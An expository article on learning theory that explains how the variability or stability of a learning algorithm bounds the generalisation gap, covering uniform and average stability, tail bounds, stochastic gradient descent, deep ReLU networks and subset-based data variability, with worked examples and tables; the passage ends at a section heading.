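# Variability of a learning algorithm across the data distribution as a measure of generalisation

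## What it means for a learning algorithm to vary

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of examples, the training set, and produces a model, which is a rule for making predictions about examples outside that set. A different training set usually produces a different model, and the algorithm's variability is how much the model changes. Theorists use variability to judge how far good results on training data will carry over to new data. The idea is that if a different draw of data would have led to nearly the same model, then the model's fit to its training data depends little on the chance features of that draw. Deriving a numerical bound from this idea requires some definitions, including one of "change".

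### Risk and the generalisation gap

The standard setting assumes a data distribution, which is an unknown probability distribution over examples, such as images with their correct labels. The training examples and all the examples the model is later used on are drawn independently from this distribution. This is a substantial assumption that rules out cases such as a spam filter that spammers adapt to.

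A loss function puts a number on how badly a model does on one example. In classification the usual choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. A model's training risk is its average loss on the training set, and its test risk is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution. The generalisation gap is test risk minus training risk, so that

test risk = training risk + generalisation gap.

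Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this identity tautological yet important. We cannot compute the test risk exactly because the distribution is unknown, but we can compute the training risk and add a bound on the gap to get a bound on the test risk.

The gap is usually positive because, as Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, the noise in the training data influences both the fitting of the model and the measurement of how well it fits. Bradley Efron named this discrepancy "optimism" in 1986. For a model fixed before the sample is drawn, the training risk is an average of n independent losses, each with the test risk as its expectation, so the gap has mean zero. It still fluctuates from sample to sample, but not by much. For losses between 0 and 1, Hardt and Recht use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds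 how far an average strays from its expectation, to show that the gap stays below √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that bound is about 0.012.

When an algorithm uses those same examples to pick the model, the losses are no longer independent of each other, so the calculation is invalid.

Formally, a learning algorithm maps data sets to models. Many algorithms are also random. Neural network training, for example, typically starts from random weights and runs through the examples in random order, so training on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. A random algorithm therefore maps each data set to a probability distribution over models. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) uses this formulation.

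### Why the size of the model class is not enough

The classical solution is to bound the gap for every model the algorithm could return, all at once. If there are N such models, then with probability at least 1 − δ none has a gap above √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n). The ln N term appears because we don't know in advance which model the algorithm will return. For infinite classes, the VC dimension multiplied by ln n plays a similar role. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For many families of models it grows with the number of parameters, and the bound then becomes useless once parameters outnumber examples.

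Neural networks have long been too large for VC-dimension bounds to be informative. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Roughly estimated, with the parameter count in place of the VC dimension, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 19, though the gap cannot exceed 1. They trained the network once with the true labels and once with random ones. Without data augmentation and weight decay, two common ways of restraining a network's fit, it reached 100% training accuracy both times. Test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

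So the gap was about 14 percentage points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same architecture and training procedure. A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples must hold in both cases, so it cannot go below 0.90 and cannot explain why the gap is so much smaller with true labels.

Considering only the small part of the class that training reaches does not answer the objection. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that if this part were small in the relevant sense, the network could not have fitted random labels, and its training error would have stayed high. They also identify a lower bound on the gap that more data cannot remove. When a model fits its training set perfectly, its gap equals its test risk, so if even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of examples because the labels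 are noisy, the gap is at least q.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a move from class-based to algorithm-based reasoning, because a class may be rich enough to fit anything while the algorithm that searches it still returns models that depend little on any single example.

### Three choices behind every measure

There are many measures of variability, with names such as stability, sensitivity and inconsistency. They differ in what they change, what they compare, and how they summarise the comparisons.

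Take the change first. The smallest is to a single example, which one can replace with a fresh draw, delete, or corrupt arbitrarily; Hardt and Recht remark that all three lead to similar bounds. A larger change is to train on a random subset of the data, or to draw a whole new training set. Or one can leave the data alone and change only the seed. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, treat the seed and the data as separate sources of variability and give each its own measure. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, have a formula that covers any change to the data. Draw a pair of data sets Z and Z′, the original and the altered one, from some joint distribution P, and compute

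E[(A(Z) − A(Z′))²],

where A(Z) is the algorithm's output, here a single number. To choose P is to choose the kind of change.

The most direct option is to compare the parameters an algorithm learns from different data sets. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses a condition of this kind, which limits the expected distance between the parameters learned from two data sets that differ in one element. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance between parameters, a limit of β on that distance gives a limit of Lβ on the change in loss. But a small change in loss does not imply that the parameters are close, because reordering a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, can change the parameter vector greatly without changing any prediction.

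Comparing predictions avoids this problem. Lei, He and colleagues measure how often two networks give different labels to the same input, averaged over the data distribution. This is easy to estimate because it doesn't require correct labels. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, likewise estimate their two measures of output change on unlabelled data. Comparing losses does require labels, but it is the most closely related to the generalisation gap, which is itself a difference between losses. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) gives another reason to compare losses: requiring the models themselves to barely change is stronger than necessary, and an algorithm that meets this requirement behaves almost like one with a constant output.

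The remaining choice is how to summarise the changes. A worst-case measure takes the largest change over all possible data sets, including ones that would practically never occur. An average over the data distribution takes the expected change when the data set, the replacement and the test point are drawn at random. Some measures called "average" fall between the two. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) defines an average-case stability that averages over which example is dropped but still takes the worst data set.

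### A worked example: the mean of n numbers

This is easier to see in an example where every quantity has an exact formula. The data are n numbers z₁, …, zₙ between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The algorithm outputs their average, w, as its prediction of the next number, and the loss on a number z is (w − z)².

A new number is independent of w, so its expected loss is its own variance plus the expected squared distance of w from μ, or σ² + σ²/n. On the training set, the average of (zᵢ − w)² has a lower expectation, σ² − σ²/n, because each training number moves w slightly towards itself. The expected gap is therefore 2σ²/n.

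If we redraw the whole sample, the two means w and w′ are independent and each has variance σ²/n, so their expected squared difference is 2σ²/n, the same as the gap. This match is specific to the mean. With squared loss, the expected gap of any algorithm is twice the average covariance between a training number and the output. An algorithm that outputs w/2 halves that covariance, so its gap halves to σ²/n, but its variability, measured as the expected squared difference between two outputs, falls to a quarter, σ²/(2n).

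For a smaller change, compare w with the mean m of a random subset of k of the n numbers. The variance of m is σ²/k and its covariance with w is σ²/n, so

E[(m − w)²] = σ²/k + σ²/n − 2σ²/n = σ²(1/k − 1/n).

Replacing one number zᵢ with a fresh draw z′ changes w by (z′ − zᵢ)/n, so the expected squared change is 2σ²/n². Changing the seed does not change w, because the algorithm has no randomness.

The worst case does not depend on the distribution. The change in loss at z factorises as (w − w′)(w + w′ − 2z). One replacement can move w by at most 1/n, when a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. The other factor is largest in magnitude when, for example, all the other numbers are 0 and the test point is 1. The loss then changes by 2/n − 1/n², just under 2/n.

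Here are the values for n = 100 when the data are zeros and ones with mean 0.01, so that σ² = 0.0099:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected generalisation gap | 2σ²/n | 0.000198 |
| Expected squared difference, two independent samples | 2σ²/n | 0.000198 |
| Expected squared difference, random half against full sample | σ²(1/k − 1/n), k = 50 | 0.000099 |
| Expected squared difference, one number redrawn | 2σ²/n² | 0.00000198 |
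| Worst-case change in loss, one number replaced | 2/n − 1/n² | 0.0199 |

The gap is about 100 times smaller than the worst case because the worst case requires a rare replacement. The data set itself can be ordinary, since a sample of 100 zeros occurs about 37% of the time. But if the incoming number is a fresh draw and we measure the loss at that number, a change anywhere near the maximum requires a 1 to replace a 0, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, just under one in a hundred.

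The worst-case figure is closer for a fair coin, which has σ² = 1/4, the largest variance possible on this interval. Even so, its gap, 1/(2n), is only about a quarter of the worst case. No single number can be tight for both coins. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) argues similarly that, in models with more parameters than examples, a bound that accounts for the algorithm but not the distribution cannot be tight for every distribution. However, the worst-case figure holds without knowledge of σ², provided that the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Without that limit it becomes infinite, whereas 2σ²/n holds for any distribution with finite variance.

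### An algorithm that ignores its data

An algorithm that outputs 0.5 whatever the training set contains has zero variability by every measure above, including the worst case. Its expected gap is also zero because the model is fixed in advance. If the data are zeros and ones, the loss is 0.25 on every number, so the gap is zero on every sample, not only on average.

The constant algorithm's test risk is also 0.25. The mean of 100 draws varies with the sample and has a positive gap, but its expected test risk is about 0.01 when the true mean is 0.01. The constant algorithm's test risk is 25 times higher despite its zero gap, because test risk is the sum of the training risk and the gap, and its training risk is high. A small gap means that the training risk is a fair guide to performance on new data, even if that performance is poor.

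Chakraborty and colleagues find that this problem arises very close to the sample mean, not only for absurd algorithms. The mean of n numbers between 0 and 1 moves by at most 1/n when one of them changes, so an algorithm can be that stable and still have a squared error that shrinks at the best possible rate. If the limit on movement is halved to 1/(2n), then by their exact formula the best algorithm (judged by its largest expected squared error over all distributions on the interval) goes only halfway from 0.5 to the sample mean. When the data are always 1, it outputs 0.75, and its squared error is 1/16 however large n becomes.

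## Replacing one training example: worst-case and average stability

To define the worst-case measure for a single replacement, take a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ), and let Sⁱ be the set that has some other example z′ in place of zᵢ. Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the loss at z of the model that algorithm A learns from S. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ γ

for every training set S, position i, replacement z′ and test point z. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002. Like any worst-case measure, it does not depend on the data distribution.

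Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, give a standard example. The algorithm picks parameters w, within a ball of radius 1, that minimise the average training loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². If the loss is convex and moving between two parameter vectors never changes it by more than the distance between them, the uniform stability γ is 1/(λn). A larger λ makes the algorithm more stable but worsens the fit, and the expected error is lowest when γ is about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, this gives γ = 0.01, which corresponds to λ = 0.01. The comparisons below use these values of n and γ.

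Uniform stability suits smooth losses better than error counts. When the loss only counts errors, replacing a training example changes the loss on a test example by either 0 or 1. A deterministic classifier therefore has γ = 1 if one replacement, in any possible data set, turns a single correct prediction into a wrong one. A randomised algorithm can have a smaller γ because its loss is averaged over random seeds before the comparison.

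### Why stability limits the expected gap

The proof takes a few lines; Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017) give a version of it in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Let z′ be a fresh draw from the data distribution. Then Sⁱ has the same distribution as S, and zᵢ is not in it, so for the model A(Sⁱ) the example zᵢ is as good as new. The expected value of ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) is therefore the expected test risk. The expected value of ℓ(A(S), zᵢ), averaged over i, is the expected training risk. Subtracting one from the other gives

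E[gap] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)].

Every difference on the right lies between −γ and γ, so the expected gap does too. The argument requires only independent draws from one distribution. How loose the bound is depends on that distribution, as the sample mean example showed.

### Bounds that hold for most training sets

A small expected gap does not rule out a large gap on the one training set used to train a model. Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from a mean to a probability, can't be applied to the gap because it requires a nonnegative quantity and, as Feldman and Vondrak point out, the gap can be negative.

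Bousquet and Elisseeff got round this by asking how far one example can move the gap. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and L. A replacement moves the test risk by at most γ. It moves the training risk by at most γ + L/n, where the L/n comes from the replaced example itself. So the gap moves by at most 2γ + L/n. McDiarmid's inequality covers functions of n independent inputs, none of which can move the function by more than c: such a function exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

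gap ≤ γ + (2γ + L/n)√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

When γ is about 1/n, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, which is as fast as one can hope for. When γ is about 1/√n, γ√n stays constant, so the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. Unfortunately, the penalised algorithm above works best when γ is about 1/√n.

The loss comes from treating the n examples as though they could all push the gap the same way at once. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, make this precise. Let gᵢ be the test risk minus the loss at zᵢ for a model trained on Sⁱ, averaged over the replacement z′. The average of the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2γ. Each gᵢ has mean zero whatever the other examples are, because its model never saw zᵢ, and any other example moves it by at most 2γ. If gᵢ did not depend on zⱼ at all, the product gᵢgⱼ would average to zero. It depends on zⱼ only slightly,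 and gⱼ depends on zᵢ only slightly, and what survives is the product of the two slight effects:

|E[gᵢgⱼ]| ≤ 4γ² for i ≠ j.

The mean square of the average of the gᵢ is then at most 4γ² + L²/n, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 4γ + L/√n, where γ is no longer multiplied by √n. Feldman and Vondrak were the first to prove a bound of this kind. They showed that, for L = 1, the mean square of the gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n.

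A mean square gives little information about rare training sets, though, and most of the later work is about how the bound should grow as δ becomes small. Feldman and Vondrak's 2018 bound is of order (√(γL) + L/√n)√ln(1/δ), which removes the √n but leaves γ under a square root. They borrowed the proof from differential privacy, a field that studies algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data. They consider running the algorithm on many independent data sets and using a stable procedure to select a run with nearly the largest gap. Stability keeps the expected gap of the selected run small, so even the largest of many gaps is small, which bounds the tail of the gap's distribution. In 2019 they made the dependence on γ linear but added logarithmic factors, giving a stability term of order γ ln n ln(n/δ).

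Bousquet and colleagues replaced ln(n/δ) by ln(1/δ) under the same conditions, which removes a term of order γ(ln n)². Their proof groups the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. Each of the log₂ n levels adds the same amount to the bound, which produces the remaining ln n, and they asked whether this ln n could also be removed.

It can. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for any uniformly stable algorithm with losses between 0 and L, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of order

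γ ln(1/δ) + L√(ln(1/δ)/n).

They handle all the examples at once instead of level by level. At a fixed δ, no further factor can be removed from the bound, because Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu had already constructed uniformly stable algorithms in 2020 whose gap is of order γ + L/√n with constant probability.

That left the factor ln(1/δ) next to γ. Bousquet and colleagues had shown it to be necessary only for a sum of random variables like the gᵢ above, with a range that grows with n, which no learning algorithm with a bounded loss produces. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) showed that the factor is also necessary for learning algorithms with a bounded loss. For every n, γ and L, there is a deterministic, uniformly stable learning problem in which the gap reaches a constant times min{L, γp + L√(p/n)} with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, for all p from 1 up to a constant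 fraction of n. Setting p = ln(1/δ) matches the upper bound up to a constant. A better bound must therefore assume more than uniform stability and a bounded loss.

The table compares the rates for n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and L = 1, without constants.

| Bound | Rate | δ = 1/e | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (γ√n + 1/√n)√ln(1/δ) | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√γ + 1/√n)√ln(1/δ) | 0.11 | 0.19 |
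| The same two, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ ln n ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The 2019 bound is better than the 2018 one for large n, but here its logarithms make it several times worse. Even the next improvement is worse than the 2018 bound at 95% confidence. Removing the last ln n tightens the bound by a factor of about six at that confidence.

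With the constants in the published theorems and δ = 0.05, the 2002 bound is about 4.9, the 2018 bound 2.6 and the logarithm-free bound 4.6. All three are vacuous, because the gap cannot exceed 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds t with probability at most its mean square divided by t², so the mean-square bound gives only √(0.0018/0.05), or about 0.19. The bounds that are logarithmic in 1/δ are smaller only when n is very large and δ is very small. For example, at n = 10⁸, γ = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm-free bound is 0.14 and Chebyshev's is 0.42.

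Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) extend the result in *Algorithmic Stability I*. If some examples can change the loss more than others, the bound can use the root mean square of the examples' individual limits instead of γ, which must be at least as large as the largest limit. The second term can use the standard deviation of the trained model's loss on new examples instead of L, but this adds a term of order L ln(1/δ)/n. For a test risk of 0.01 and losses between 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.1, so the second term shrinks at least tenfold.

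For random algorithms, their theorem requires only that replacing one training example change the loss little in mean square over the seeds. The theorem then bounds the root-mean-square gap over seeds for most training sets, though a single seed can still have a larger gap. They also remove the ln n from bounds on excess risk, the amount by which a model's test risk exceeds the best in its class. When the loss has gradients of norm at most G and curvature of at least λ in every direction, the model with the lowest training risk has an excess risk of order G² ln(1/δ)/(λn).

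### Averaging over the data distribution

The proof that γ bounds the expected gap used γ only in its last step. The earlier steps were all equalities, and they show that the expected gap equals the expected rise in the loss on a training example when a fresh draw replaces that example in the training set. This expected rise is called the average stability. The equality holds for every algorithm and every distribution, provided that the expectations exist.

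The identity does not give a bound by itself, because one of its two terms is the expected loss on an example the model did not see. That term is the expected test risk, which is the quantity we wanted to know. To get a bound, we have to limit the average stability separately, using facts about the algorithm and the distribution.

Average stability can also hide large changes in loss, because positive changes on some training sets can cancel negative changes on others. Suppose that the correct label is always 1 and no two inputs coincide. One model, a memoriser, outputs 1 on its training inputs and 0 everywhere else, so its training risk is 0, its test risk is 1 and its gap is 1. The opposite model outputs 0 on its training inputs and 1 everywhere else, so its gap is −1. Now consider an algorithm that returns the memoriser if its first training input lies below the median of the distribution,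 and the opposite model otherwise. Its average stability and expected gap are both exactly zero, even though the gap is either 1 or −1 on every training set.

### Notions in between

Several definitions average over more than uniform stability does and still keep some hold on single training sets.

| Notion | What it averages over | What stays worst-case | Guarantee for a single training set |
|---|---|---|---|
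| Uniform stability | Nothing | Training set, replacement, test point | Grows with ln(1/δ) |
| Locally elastic stability | The examples on which the size of the change depends | The rest of the training set | Exponential tail kept |
| Almost-everywhere stability | Training set, replacement and test point, through the probability of an exception | The size of the change outside the exceptions | Lost once δ is smaller than the chance of an exception |
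| Hypothesis stability | Training set, replacement, test point | The position i at most | Grows with 1/√δ |
| Average stability | The same, with signs | The position i at most | None |

Hypothesis stability is the expected absolute change in loss. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative changes from cancelling. If losses are bounded, a hypothesis stability of h gives a mean-square generalisation gap of order h + 1/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is at most of order √((h + 1/n)/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For h = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.45 without constants, compared with 0.05 for the best bound from uniform stability.

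Stability can miss a generalisation gap if the change in loss is measured only at points outside the training set. Take an algorithm that always returns the memoriser. It mislabels a test point outside the training set both before and after the replacement, so the change there is zero, although the gap is 1. The loss changes only at the example that was removed from the training set. Stability at outside points is still useful for controlling the leave-one-out error, which is computed by training n times, each time without one example, and averaging the losses on the examples left out. Bousquet and colleagues suggest this estimate for models that fit their training data perfectly, since their training risk is zero and therefore uninformative. For that purpose, uniform stability would need a weaker definition that ignores test points in the training set, and they add that useful stability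 results for realistic algorithms of this kind would still take more work.

In 2002 Samuel Kutin and Partha Niyogi proposed definitions that allow exceptions, called almost-everywhere stability and training stability. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − q over the training set, the replacement and the test point, the model's output changes by at most ε. If the loss obeys the same condition at the replaced example, the expected gap is at most ε + qL. The definition does not rule out rare, large gaps. An algorithm could return a constant on most training sets, memorise on a fraction q/2 of them, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Its gap can still be as large as L with probability q/2, so no bound that uses only ε and q can guarantee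 a small gap with probability greater than 1 − q/2.

Zhun Deng, Hangfeng He and Weijie Su introduced locally elastic stability in 2021. It is based on the observation that removing a picture of a cat from the training set may change a network's output on other cats but not on trucks. It replaces the single number γ with a limit that depends on both the removed example and the test point. This limit must still hold for every training set, which is why an exponential tail is possible, but the bound can average it over the data distribution, whereas uniform stability has to use the worst pair.

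### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent is the method behind most neural network training, and it shows well what one gains by averaging over the distribution. It starts from parameters w₁. At step t it takes one training example z and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss f on that example:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ∇f(wₜ, z),

where αₜ is the step size.

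Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that the method is uniformly stable in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015). Imagine two runs, with the same starting point and the same order of examples, on training sets that differ in one place. The runs coincide until the differing example comes up. At that step the two gradients may point in opposite directions, so the runs move apart by at most 2αₜL, where L is now the greatest length of a gradient. At every other step both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, such a step never increases the distance between them. Each step hits the differing example with probability 1/n, so the expected distance after T steps is at most (2L/n)(α₁ + … + α_T). A distance of d changes the loss by at most Ld, hence

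γ ≤ (2L²/n)(α₁ + … + α_T).

Shorter training means smaller γ. With step sizes c/√t and a single pass through the data, the step sizes sum to at most 2c√n, and γ is at most 4cL²/√n. The 2002 tail bound fails when γ is of order 1/√n. If the loss is strongly convex, steps that use the same example in both runs bring the two runs closer together, and the method stays stable however long it runs.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a step on an example that both runs share can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αₜβ, where β is the fastest rate at which any gradient changes. Hardt, Recht and Singer limit this growth with step sizes c/t. The differing example probably comes up late, when the steps are already small. For non-convex losses, *Train faster, generalize better* allows the number of steps to grow slightly faster than n.

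L and β are worst-case constants that must hold for every parameter vector and every example, so a good starting point or easy data does not change them. Where possible, Kuzborskij and Lampert replace them with average values encountered when training starts from w₁. They bound average stability at the worst position i, assuming a single pass through the data in random order. The loss must be non-negative and smooth with bounded gradients, and along the whole path the gradient on a random example must have variance at most σ² around the gradient of the test risk.

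In the convex case, with step sizes c/√t of at most 1/β, they prove that the average stability is of order

√(c(R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where R(w₁) is the test risk of the starting point and R* is the lowest test risk that any parameters achieve. The risk enters through the gradients. The two runs separate only when they reach the differing example, and the amount depends on how long the gradient is there. Long gradients all along the path would mean that the risk was falling steeply all the way, and it has only R(w₁) − R* to fall. The noise in the gradients escapes this argument, so σ gets a term of its own.

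Hardt, Recht and Singer's bound for the same step sizes is of order √T/n. For T = n = 10,000 and c = 1, ignoring constants, it is 0.01, and Kuzborskij and Lampert's is 0.001√(R(w₁) − R*) + 0.01σ. The second bound can be smaller by a factor of ten or more, but only when σ is well below 1. If gradients differ strongly between examples, the σ term dominates and a good starting point hardly helps. Hardt, Recht and Singer's bound is on uniform stability, which also implies tail bounds, whereas Kuzborskij and Lampert's is on average stability and so limits only the expected gap, as Feldman and Vondrak note about their paper.

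The non-convex case brings in curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its spectral norm is the sharpest curvature in any direction. When two runs take a shared step, the distance between them grows by a factor that depends on the curvature where they are. That cannot be much more than the curvature at w₁ unless they have travelled far, and how far they travel depends again on the starting risk and the noise. The relevant curvature κ is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of β and

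E‖∇²f(w₁, z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w₁) − R*))),

where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes. For losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes c/t, the average stability is at most

((1 + 1/(cκ))/n) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cκ)) · (rT)^(cκ/(1+cκ)),

with r the expected test risk of the trained model. The worst-case bound has a similar form with β in place of κ. If the training risk goes to zero fast enough, a single pass gives an expected gap of order 1/n, where the general rate is n^(−1/(1+cκ)).

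Kuzborskij and Lampert conclude that training should start in a flat region with low risk, and they propose choosing among several pretrained models on that basis. The mechanism in the proof supports this conclusion, but the formula supports it only partly, because the factor 1 + 1/(cκ) grows as κ shrinks. With T = n = 10,000 and 2cL² = r = 1, the formula gives 0.020 at cκ = 1, 0.0025 at cκ = 0.1, and 0.011 at cκ = 0.01. The final increase comes from an approximation in the proof. Using a larger κ in the formula avoids it, but then lower curvature no longer improves the bound.

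This difficulty is real because the theorem's step-size condition requires c to be at most 1/β and at most 1/(16β²(ln T)²). For T = 10,000 and any β of 1 or more, cκ is then at most roughly 0.001, well inside the range where the formula gets worse as curvature falls.

They also tested the bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with about 18,000 parameters. The data-dependent bound was roughly ten times smaller than the worst-case one, and smaller still when training started from partly trained networks. But they estimated β at about 1,692 and used c = 0.001, which is above the 1/β limit. For a run of 1,000 steps, the other condition would require a c about two million times smaller, and the parameters would hardly move with steps that small. The experiment therefore compares the sizes of two formulas on realistic inputs, but does not give a guarantee for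 the network they trained.

### When deep ReLU networks are stable

El Harzli and colleagues describe two obstacles to applying such results to deep networks. The bounds usually become vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds n, which is when large networks reach zero training error. They also require the parameters to stay close when one training example is replaced, although very different parameters can produce the same predictions. The paper avoids both problems by leaving out the training procedure and studying the network that fits every training label exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. This minimum-norm solution idealises the result of long training with weight decay.

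The networks are fully connected, without bias terms, and use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. There are three main conditions for stability:

- Some network whose weight matrices all have norm at most B fits the data, however large the training set becomes.
- One layer of the trained network, layer k, has a weight matrix of almost rank one, so that it passes on little more than a single number.
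- That number, as a function of the input, is itself stable: with probability at least 1 − q it changes by at most ε when one training example changes, where ε shrinks like a power of 1/n.

Given a large enough n, the output of the whole network then changes by at most a constant times

(1 + B^(2D−k+1) + aB^(3D−k+1))ε

with the same probability. Here D is the number of layers, and a measures how far layer k is from rank one.

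If layer k has rank exactly one, the later layers receive a single number. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so these layers can only multiply the number by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The training labels determine these constants, because the network must exactly fit the examples that both training sets share. If the number were tiny on a training example, the constant would have to be huge, and a slight change in the number would change the output a lot. The minimum-norm condition rules this out, because huge constants need large weights.

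The factor multiplying ε can be very large. In the full theorem, it is 8,193 for B = 2, eight layers and k = 7, even when a = 0.

The almost-rank-one layer is there for more than convenience. El Harzli and colleagues construct a three-layer network that is unstable even though its early part is stable. The training set has two examples, a positive one at (1/2, 0) and a negative one at (0, 1/10). Moving the positive example to (1/4, 0) leaves the early part unchanged but doubles the network's output at (1/2, 0), from 1 to 2. The predicted label there stays positive, so a loss that counts errors would not change, but this small example shows that stability can be lost between the early layers and the output.

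It is less clear how often real networks meet the conditions. The third condition, that the early part of the network is stable, is an assumption, and the paper does not establish when it holds. The second follows from minimum norm only for very deep networks. If a three-layer network with B = 2 can fit the data, the available theorem guarantees a layer within 10% of rank one at 22 layers, and one within 1% only at about 209 layers. The condition becomes stricter as n grows, so this argument cannot guarantee it for all n at any fixed depth.

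Trained networks seem to reach this point sooner. El Harzli and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with the classes grouped into two labels. Some layers came close to rank one, and closer with more data. The early part of the network and the whole network became more stable at similar rates. However, the experiments compared five networks with the same initial weights trained on separate sets of examples, so they measured the effect of changing the entire training set, a much larger change than the one in the theorem.

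The result also concerns outputs rather than the generalisation gap. To bound the gap, El Harzli and colleagues insert their stability level into the high-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms, which is valid only if q = 0. If q is positive and the loss varies smoothly with the output, one still gets a bound on the expected gap, with an extra term proportional to q.

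## Training on a subset: how much data is needed to reproduce the model

An algorithm can be insensitive to the loss of any single example and still need most of its data. A stricter test is to discard a large part of the training set, train again from scratch, and measure how often the new model disagrees with the old one. If a tenth of the data is enough to reproduce the model, the other nine tenths had little influence on it. Whether they can serve as a test set depends on how the tenth was chosen.

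### Data variability

Lei and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in a preprint of June 2022, which reached print in January 2025. Take a training set S of n examples, and call any subset with ηn of them an η-subset. Let f be a model trained on S and g a model trained on an η-subset T. For a fixed η, the algorithm has data variability (ε, η) on S if

ε = inf_T P(f(x) ≠ g(x)),

where the infimum runs over all η-subsets, and the probability is over a new input x and the random seeds of both training runs. A finite training set has finitely many subsets, so the infimum is just the smallest disagreement that any of them achieves. The full name is data decision boundary variability, after the surface on which a classifier's predicted label changes. At η = 1 both models train on the same data, and ε reduces to seed variability.

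Because of the infimum, one good subset is enough, but finding it may require knowing the whole training set. Suppose 100 coin flips contain exactly 50 ones and the algorithm outputs their mean. A subset with a single 0 and a single 1 also has mean 0.5, so 2% of the data reproduces the output perfectly. A random pair does so only about half the time, and picking a good pair reliably requires first knowing the mean of all 100 flips.

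### The measured curves

The curve of ε against η shows how quickly a growing subset comes to reproduce the full model. Lei and colleagues estimated such curves for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They used training sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images and ten values of η from 0.1 to 1. They trained ten networks for each combination of dataset, training set size and η, for a total of 1,000.

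Nobody can search all the subsets, because the number of ways to choose 5,000 images out of 50,000 has about 7,000 digits. Lei and colleagues instead used selection via proxy, which ranks training examples by importance using a model that needs less compute, and kept the top of the ranking. The disagreement for any particular subset is at least the infimum, so apart from estimation error, the measured curves lie on or above the true ones.

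With larger training sets, ε fell faster at small η and ended lower at η = 1. At η = 0 there is no training data, so Lei and colleagues set ε to the disagreement of a random guess, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.99 for a hundred. They extrapolated from these curves to their Assumption 2, that ε goes to zero as n goes to infinity, even while η shrinks to zero. They also suggested that the area under the curve might predict generalisation better than seed variability, which is a single point on the curve, but they did not compare the area with test accuracy.

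The curves are a little harder to interpret because the same fraction η gives a larger subset when the training set is larger. At η = 0.1, the subset has 5,000 images when n = 50,000 but only 200 when n = 2,000, and a network trained on 200 images will often disagree with almost any other network. The steeper fall for large training sets therefore partly reflects larger subsets, so we can't attribute it to greater redundancy alone.

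### Sample compression

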